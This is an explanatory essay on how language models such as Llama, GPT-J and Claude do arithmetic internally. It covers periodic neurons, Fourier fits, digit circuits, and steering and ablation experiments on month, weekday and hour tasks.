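Suppose one neuron responds to every result that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. There are 60 such results, from 2 to 297, and 9,223 prompts produce them. Another neuron responds only to the results 2 and 7. Those two results account for 8,358 of the 9,223 prompts, so the second neuron scores at least 91% for the remainder rule.

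The list label doesn't distinguish the two neurons either. The method assigns it when two to four results account for enough of the prompts whose answers the neuron promotes most. For the first neuron, 2 and 7 account for 91% of these prompts. Both neurons can therefore receive both labels, although one follows a rule over 60 results and the other responds to only two. Even a neuron that responds only to 2 would score at least 82% for the remainder rule.

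The other 865 prompts, whose results are 12, 17, 22 and so on, distinguish them. Weighting each result equally, instead of each prompt, would make the difference obvious, because the second neuron would then match only two of the 60 results.

Nikankin and colleagues label one of their example neurons {1, 2, 7, 8}. They describe such results as unrelated, but these four leave a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 6. If the neuron follows that rule, it should also respond to 13 and 14. Only 465 prompts have those results, compared with about 31,600 for the four on the list, so the neuron's response to them would barely affect the label. The pattern is weak evidence for the rule, because one in ten sets of four numbers from 0 to 9 consists of two separate pairs of neighbours, and the neuron could equally be responding to two short ranges.

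### Rules that aren't on the menu

The method has no label for "a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 6", because each remainder label allows only one remainder. At best, it could give a neuron that followed this rule a label that partly fits. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the possible labels by looking for patterns that people can recognise, and that the 9% of neurons without a label may follow rules they didn't think of.

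A label can also be too broad. One subtraction neuron has the label "multiple of 8", but the ten numbers that its output weights promote most are 192, 384, 288, 576, 336, 672, 96, 224, 608 and 768. All ten are multiples of 16, and nine are multiples of 32. If the neuron promoted all multiples of 8 equally, the chance that the top ten would all be multiples of 16 would be about 1 in 1,000. The neuron seems to promote numbers more strongly the more times they can be halved, rather than follow a remainder rule.

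Several labels can also describe one rule. One multiplication neuron has separate labels for the first number, the second number and the result being a multiple of 13. Because 13 is prime, a product is a multiple of 13 exactly when at least one of the two numbers is, so the three labels don't indicate three unrelated functions. The ten numbers the neuron promotes most are all multiples of 13. This neuron also shows that remainder rules in language models aren't limited to the periods 2, 5 and 10.

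One neuron in the model's first layer, where neurons respond to single numbers, fires for numbers near 17 and near 170. No period explains this pattern, because a neuron that fired periodically would also fire at many other numbers. But both groups include numbers written with a 1 followed by a 7, so the neuron may follow a simple rule about digits.

### Fitting neurons with waves

In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a formula to each neuron's preactivation (its total input before the activation function) instead of choosing labels from a list. They used a fast approximation to estimate each neuron's effect on addition and selected the top 4,587, or about 1%. With all other neurons fixed at their average values, the model still solved 80% of the prompts.

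For the sum of a and b, each from 0 to 99, the formula is

N(a, b) = Σ c(t) × t + Σ c(T, t) × cos(2π(t − d(T, t))/T),

where t is a, b and a + b in turn, and T is 2, 5, 10 and 100. This gives three straight-line terms and twelve waves. Each line has a slope, and each wave has a height and a phase, so 27 fitted values describe a neuron's response to 10,000 prompts.

When the researchers replaced the model's real preactivations with the fitted ones, the model kept about 75% of its performance. The formula fitted the more influential neurons better. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 depended mainly on waves in a and b separately, and those from layer 19 onwards mainly on waves in a + b.

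The fits are good evidence that periodic structure accounts for much of what these neurons respond to, but not that each neuron follows one rule, since the formula allows four periods at once. The formula also can't fully describe some simple rules. For example, if a neuron's preactivation is 1 for sums ending in 7 and 0 for all others, an exact fit requires the additional periods 3⅓ and 2½. Without them, the formula would capture only 56% of the variance. Such neurons could account for part of the missing performance.

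A neuron can also fit both descriptions. If its preactivation is a wave of period 10 lowered by 0.9, it is positive only for sums ending in 7. Nikankin and colleagues would label this neuron a detector for one last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark would label it a single wave, because they measure the neuron before the activation function cuts off most of the response.

The neurons' effects on the output are harder to describe. They tend to promote answers at regular intervals, often with the same period as their input, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that simple waves don't fit these effects well. The intervals may explain some of GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% are exactly 10 too low and 28% are exactly 10 too high.

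The two studies partly disagree about Llama. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the Llama neurons in the earlier study look different from those they found in GPT-J. They suspect this is because Llama's neurons are gated, meaning that they multiply two functions of the input instead of using one. Multiplying waves can create periods that aren't in Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula, such as 3⅓.

### Are remainder neurons parts of digit circuits?

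Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, suggest that many of these neurons belong to larger groups that each compute one digit of the answer. A neuron that responds to results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 would then help compute the last digit, because those results end in 4 or 9. A neuron that responds to results from 200 to 290 would help compute the hundreds digit.

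To find the groups, they looked for neurons whose activations vary little among sums with the same two digits in the units place, such as 7 + 1, but differ between those sums and sums with other units digits. They then tested the groups by swapping activations between prompts. For 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. This should change only the last digit, giving 573.

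In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. Other digits mostly stayed the same. Even when the new units digits should have produced a carry, the tens digit usually didn't increase, so the model seems to handle carrying elsewhere. But the three groups together contain about 60% of the neurons in an average layer, so the swaps are weak evidence about any individual neuron.

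The evidence about individual neurons comes from a small exploratory check of the 20 highest-scoring neurons per group in each of ten layers. Some of these neurons matched labels from Nikankin and colleagues, and these labels usually fit the neuron's group. For example, a neuron labelled for even results was in the units group, and one labelled for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group.

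A neuron that responds to parity or to the remainder modulo 5 will almost certainly match the units group, because a number's last digit determines both. A neuron whose response is a smooth wave of period 5 and a neuron with separate responses to 4 and 9 would both belong to that group, so membership doesn't show which kind of neuron it is.

Remainders modulo 3, 7 or 13 are a better test because they depend on all the digits together. If remainder neurons are only parts of digit circuits, there should be none for these moduli. The AUROC search in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found none for 3 or 7 in addition, which supports this prediction. The neuron for multiples of 13 is an exception, but it is a multiplication neuron, and Baeumel and colleagues tested only addition and subtraction.

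### Symbols, words and code

If a neuron follows a rule about numbers, it should follow the same rule however the problem is written. Naganna and colleagues gave Llama 3 models the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. They found the most influential neurons for each format, kept those on all three lists, and labelled each neuron once per format.

In Llama 3 8B, 54% of the addition neurons received exactly the same types of label in all three formats, compared with 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels among neurons. For the other three operations, the share was between 20% and 25%, compared with 1% to 2% after shuffling. Partial agreement was much higher, with the types a neuron received in two formats overlapping by 75% on average across the operations.

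The number of labels of each type also changed little for the results of additions, with 596 remainder labels in symbols, 606 in code and 558 in word problems. The number of labels about the range of one input number changed more, falling from 167 in symbols to 96 in code.

These comparisons use broad types, so they don't show that a neuron follows the same exact rule in each format. A neuron that matched "remainder 2 modulo 5" in symbols and "odd" in code would count as consistent, because both are remainder labels for the result. The comparisons also include only neurons that were influential in all three formats, so they leave out any that changed roles so much that they lost their influence in one of them.

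The researchers also tested problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying those of random neurons corrected almost none. The formats therefore rely on many of the same neurons. But those neurons already carry much of the answer, so the transfer would probably work whatever rule each neuron followed.

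### Operand plots and activity outside arithmetic

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku using features instead of neurons. They trained a substitute for the model's neuron layers that has many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they made an operand plot, a 100-by-100 grid that shows the feature's activity for every addition of two numbers from 0 to 99.

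In the plots, a feature that depends on the approximate sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that depends on last digits appears as a regular grid of points. One feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. For 36 + 59, it activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Other features represent an approximate sum near 92, and combining this with the last digit gives 95.

The plots can also show why a feature responds to cases that don't seem to belong. If a feature adds up a contribution from each number and fires when the total is positive, then a feature that fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. Both pairs of sums use the same four contributions, so they have the same combined total, and if both totals in the first pair are positive, at least one in the second must be. An extra case may therefore be a side effect of how the feature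 combines its inputs rather than a second thing it detects.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where the next number was the end time of an observation. It had begun at minute 6, and similar observations lasted about 39 minutes, so the model predicted 45. Another example was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995.

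The rule about last digits explains why the feature responds to all of these texts, though someone who saw only the texts might conclude that it responds to three unrelated things, astronomy, citations and sums. The researchers tested the rule on the citation by replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the rule implies. The examples don't prove that the rule covers everything the feature responds to, but they show that a feature can follow one rule even when the topics that activate it seem unrelated.

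Some important number features respond to numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, a pattern that a few waves can't describe. Another feature promotes "simple numbers", the researchers' term for small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. No single period or digit pattern covers these numbers, so tests for periodic rules would class the feature as a composite detector, even if the numbers belong together because people use them often.

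## What do interventions reveal that firing patterns cannot?

A firing pattern shows which inputs activate a unit, but not what the rest of the network does with the unit's output. Researchers find that out by changing an internal value and seeing how the network's answer changes.

If a group of units represents each sum as a point on a circle of 10, rotating that point by a tenth of the circle should raise the last digit of the answer by one. This should hold for any starting number and in every task that uses the circle. If the group instead consists of detectors for unrelated values, we would not expect a change that turns 7 into 8 to also turn 23 into 24, or to have any particular effect in another task.

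*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark had already swapped fitted helices into a model's number vectors, but the newer experiments examine the circles in individual neurons and in tasks that aren't written as sums.

### Months, weekdays and hours

The researchers asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. They also gave it ordinary addition problems with two numbers from 1 to 100.

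Language models place months and weekdays on circles, but the model's mistakes suggest that it doesn't add six months to August by moving six steps round a circle of 12. With months numbered from January, the model was always right when the month and the offset added up to 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when they added up to more. Moving round a circle would be equally easy in both cases. The location of the circles is also evidence against this method. Probes found a circle of months at the word "August", but at the end of the prompt, where the model works out its answer, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The model had already combined the month and the offset in layer 18.

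The researchers located that step with distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions that carry one variable. To find the directions for the starting month, for example, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on two prompts, such as "six months after October" and "two months after April".
2. Copy the part of the internal vector that lies along a small set of directions from the first run into the second.
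3. Adjust the directions, but not the model, until the output is what a swap of the starting month should give. Here that is December, two months after October.
4. Test the directions on new pairs of prompts.

The search used at most 16 of the vector's 4,096 dimensions and didn't specifically target periodic patterns. It allowed only linear maps, which avoids the problem Sutter and colleagues found with arbitrarily complex maps.

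Just before the neurons of layer 18, such swaps changed the starting point or the offset separately 93% to 99% of the time in the three calendar and clock tasks. Just after those neurons, swapping the inputs worked much less well, but swapping the answer succeeded 85% to 98% of the time. In ordinary addition, the two inputs were harder to separate (62% and 64%), but the answer was just as easy to swap (97%).

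### Moving a sum from one task to another

Feucht and colleagues then copied the answer from one task into another. When they copied the answer to 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that 14 stands for if we keep counting past December. At layer 18, such swaps gave the expected result at least 40% of the time in all three tasks. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly.

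In the other direction, copying the answer from "six months after August" into an addition made the model output 14 rather than 2, the number for February. The output was never a month name. The sums 9 and 21 gave different outputs, although both stand for September. When the model had answered a month question wrongly, the swap still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. The model can therefore work out that twenty months after October is month 30 and still fail to convert 30 to June.

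These swaps show that the tasks share a representation of the sum, but not that this representation is periodic. The tasks could instead share a set of detectors, one for each number.

### The +100 echo

A more informative side effect was that copying "six months after August" into an addition raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, sometimes making 114 the most likely answer. Feucht and colleagues call this an echo, and they also found it for weekdays and hours.

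Periodic coding predicts this error. The periods found in the model are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Numbers less than 100 apart differ on at least one circle. For example, 64 matches 14 on the circles for periods 2, 5, 10 and 50 but is on the opposite side of the circle for period 20. A detector for the number 14 alone would give no reason to expect 114.

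However, separate detectors for each digit would produce the same echo if the swap carried over the last two digits but not the hundreds digit. Feucht and colleagues suggest something similar, that the model doesn't represent the hundreds place in these tasks because the sums are always small. Independent swaps by Baeumel and colleagues show that the hundreds digit can change by itself. Levy and Geva also found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. The echo is therefore evidence against a separate detector for each whole number, but not against detectors for digits.

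### Steering by phase

Feucht and colleagues tested the circles directly by training linear probes on ordinary addition. The probes read the sine and cosine of 2πn/T from the model's vector, where n is the sum and T is the period. They tried every period from 1 to 150, and the probes worked well for 2, 5, 10 and 20. The signal for longer periods was strong but less sharply tied to particular values. Feucht and colleagues chose 50 and 100 partly because they suit base ten.

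They then used these probes to change the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. For each period, the two probes give the current position on a circle, at a distance r from its centre. To make the model act as if the sum were m, the researchers moved that position to

αr × (cos(2πm/T), sin(2πm/T)),

where α sets the strength of the change. For example, "four months after March" gives a sum of 7. To change the answer from July to June, they had to turn the circle of 10 back by 36 degrees, the circle of 5 by 72 and the circle of 2 by 180, with smaller turns on the circles of 20 and 50.

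This moved probability to the intended answer in every task, averaged over prompts. The targets covered all twelve months, all seven weekdays and every hour from 0 to 23, so the effect wasn't limited to a few favourable numbers. Because the probes were trained only on additions, the experiment tests both whether phase affects the answer and whether that effect transfers to new tasks.

But the researchers had to set α to 10, which places the vector ten times its normal distance from the centre of each circle. Results also varied by prompt. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire, where many of the researchers work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because α had to be so large. The experiment is good evidence that later layers can read the circles, but weaker evidence that the circles normally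 determine the answer on their own.

Moving all the circles together probably matters. Levy and Geva's digit edits, which usually missed the intended number, also changed phase. They gave one digit's circle a half-turn, which should add 5 to that digit modulo 10 and turn 375 into 325, for example. A half-turn for the last digit should also change whether the number is odd or even. If the model has a separate circle for parity, the edit leaves it unchanged, so one circle represents an odd number and the other an even one.

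Periodic coding may explain why two experiments imply different numberings of the weekdays. When the researchers copied sums from weekday questions into additions, the outputs were 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. But steering worked best when they treated Saturday as 0, which they couldn't fully explain. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the next Monday is 12. For weekdays, they steered only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, on which 10, 11 and 12 have the same positions as 0, 1 and 2, so the two numberings may be equivalent there.

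### Twenty-eight neurons

To find the neurons that compute the sum, Feucht and colleagues looked at what each of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 writes. Every neuron has a fixed output direction, which its activation scales up, down or into reverse. They scored each neuron by how much of that direction lies in the subspace they had found for the answer:

score = (length of the part inside the subspace) / (total length).

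A random direction would score about 0.06 for a 16-dimensional subspace. The researchers chose a cutoff of 0.4 by eye, which left 28 neurons for addition, or 0.2% of the layer. They repeated the selection for the other tasks and found 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of the neurons found for these other tasks were among the 28 for addition.

Averaging each neuron's activation over prompts with the same sum shows that the 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group also writes to the circle of its own period. For example, the output direction of a neuron that fires with period 5 matches the probes for period 5 better than those for any other period up to 150. The output directions of different groups are at right angles, so one group can change its circle without affecting the others.

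One period-10 neuron responds in the same way to 06:00, 16:00 and June, the sixth month. The two hours and the month number all leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 10. Someone who saw only the words that activate the neuron might mistake it for a detector of a month and two unrelated times of day.

Llama's neurons each multiply two functions of the input, and 17 of the 28 use one function mainly for the starting point and the other mainly for the offset, at least in the questions about hours. In one period-5 neuron, one function responds when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The neuron therefore responds strongly to six hours after 15:00 but not to four hours after 17:00, although both sums are 21. It covers only some of the cases where the sum leaves a remainder of 1, so other neurons have to cover the rest.

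As in Gromov's network, multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b produces a wave in a + b.

### Working out 18 + 4

For the question "What time is it four hours after 18:00?", each group has its own small addition to do.

| Circle | Position of 18 | Position of 4 | Position of the sum | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 36° |
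| 50 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 158° |
| 100 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 79° |

We can picture each neuron's contribution as an arrow on its group's circle, with a length set by its activation. Adding up a group's arrows gives the group's answer. With the model's real activations for this question, the totals for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 pointed in roughly the right directions, while the groups for 50 and 100 were barely active.

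The active groups alone can't determine the answer. Their periods all divide 20, so they fit 2, 22, 42 and 62 equally well, which correspond to 02:00, 22:00, 18:00 and 14:00. The model must use something else to determine that the sum is about 20, perhaps neurons that the cutoff excluded or information about size from earlier layers.

### Removing the neurons

The table gives the model's accuracy, in percent, after changes to layer 18 alone. For the three cyclic tasks, it covers offsets of up to one full cycle.

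| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Signs of the 28 reversed | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |

Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition by 70 percentage points, while removing the other 14,308 lowered it by 8. The 28 neurons also mattered for reworded questions. Without them, accuracy on one rewording of the weekday question fell from 95% to 50%. A question about the time of a flight was an exception. Accuracy fell from 39% to 23% without the 28 neurons, but to 20% with only those neurons, so accuracy on that wording depends at least as much on the rest of the layer.

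These figures show that the 28 neurons are important, but detectors of unrelated values could be just as important. We can learn more about the rule from the type of error. Reversing a neuron's sign shifts its wave by half a cycle, so reversing all 28 gives every circle a half-turn. This adds 5 on the circle of 10, which changes whether the sum is even or odd, but adds 10 on the circle of 20, which does not. No number fits both, which is consistent with the collapse in accuracy. Reversing only the groups for 2 and 10 would be a better test. Adding 5 to the sum also gives those two circles a half-turn and leaves the circle of 5 unchanged, so the last digit should shift by 5.

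The researchers did remove one group separately, the two of the 28 neurons that have period 2. They push the output in opposite directions. One fires when an even and an odd number are added, and the other fires when both are even but not when both are odd, so the second isn't simply a detector of even sums. Without these two neurons, probability in the months task moved from the correct answer to neighbouring months of the wrong parity, for example from June towards May and July.

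This is what we'd expect if the neurons supply parity. But the nearest neighbours of a number always have the opposite parity, so any loss of precision could look similar. Comparing this result with the period-5 group would help separate the two explanations. If the circles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 counted equally, removing the circle of 2 would make errors of one the most likely, while removing the circle of 5 would make errors of two the most likely. A general loss of precision would favour errors of one in both cases.

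### Did the selection favour periodic neurons?

Feucht and colleagues didn't select neurons for being periodic, but their score may still favour periodic ones. The circles they found take up 11 dimensions (one for period 2 and two for each other period), and the probes for these circles overlap substantially with the 16-dimensional subspace for the answer. A neuron that writes strongly to this subspace is therefore likely to write to at least one circle. It is more surprising that the neuron also fires with that circle's period, since the score doesn't depend on when a neuron fires.

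Neurons that promote a single answer can also score low because the subspace is small. Suppose each of the 199 possible sums, from 2 to 200, had its own direction, with all the directions at right angles and the subspace within their span. A neuron that promoted one sum would then have on average 16/199 of its squared length in the subspace, for a score of about 0.28. Most such neurons would miss the cutoff of 0.4, even if they helped the model add.

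The model still got 86% of additions right when only the 28 periodic neurons remained in layer 18, so the other neurons can't contribute much there. But the new errors came mostly from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons with long periods, though neurons that respond to ranges of large numbers would also explain the errors. The result is also weak evidence about other layers, and the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled came from 16 layers.

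A different selection method finds many of the same neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ranked the neurons of layer 18 by their estimated effect on the model's prediction, ignoring the subspace. The top 40 for addition included 17 of the 28, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. For weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of 15. Testing whether the other 23 neurons in the addition top 40 are also periodic would be a good check on the selection of the 28.

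Shilov and colleagues also searched ten million passages of text for neurons that tend to matter together, without specifying any task. One group has eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 and handles addition. In a sentence about 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, the model predicted "three" as the next word, but without this group it predicted "four".

Their results also show why removing neurons one at a time can be misleading. Six neurons help the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them made almost no difference because the others compensated, but removing all six changed most predictions substantially.

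A fairer test of how common periodic neurons are would start without regard to what the neurons write:

1. Take a random sample of neurons from several layers, and add those with the largest estimated effects on the answer.
2. Fit each neuron's responses to some additions with a wave, a mixture of waves, a range, a digit pattern or a short list, and use the fit to predict its responses to others.
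3. Replace the neuron's activation with the one it has when one input is a full period higher. For a period-10 neuron, the activation from 16 + 8 should work as well as the one from 6 + 8.
4. Replace it with the activation from half a period away, which should change the answer. Otherwise a neuron that does nothing would pass the previous step.
5. Repeat the replacements for months and hours, using the rule fitted to addition.

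If neurons can compensate for one another, the replacements would have to cover the whole group at once. A detector of unrelated values could pass some of these tests by chance, but we would not expect it to pass them across many numbers and tasks.

### Does the result hold in other models?

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and warn that the mechanism may not exist in other models. In small networks trained on modular arithmetic, the periodic patterns visible in the activations are often the ones the networks use. *Progress measures for grokking* showed this by removing frequencies, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) found that five Fourier components were necessary and sufficient for its networks' performance.

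A model can represent numbers in a clear periodic pattern even when steering along that pattern rarely produces the intended answer. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) found that sums in Gemma4-12B-it, a newer model that reads both text and images, form a clear circle of 10 by layer 38. But steering with the Fourier directions made the intended number the top prediction only about 5% of the time, roughly chance, compared with 52% for the same kind of steering in Llama-3.1-8B.

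They also used distributed alignment search to find the directions that control the answer in each model, and ranked them by how closely they matched the Fourier directions. The 11 closest recovered 84% of the full effect in Llama but only 23% in Gemma. Part of this gap arises because those 11 were a larger share of the directions in Llama (11 of 16) than in Gemma (11 of 22). But Gemma's other 11 directions recovered just 7%, and the full effect appeared only when both sets were used together.

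The way the models write numbers may contribute. Llama writes any number up to 999 as one token, while Gemma writes one digit at a time, so it has to produce the first digit while storing the rest. Juan and colleagues found that some of the controlling directions do store later digits. When two numbers shared their first digit, swapping these directions left that digit unchanged and changed the next one as intended in 78% of cases. A circle that describes the whole sum could therefore be easy to see at this point but not be enough to control the next token.

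In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a probe could also read whether a digit receives a carry, but pushing the model's vector along the probe's direction at one token and one layer wasn't enough to control the answer. The carry may be spread over several tokens or layers, so a change at a single point might miss most of it.
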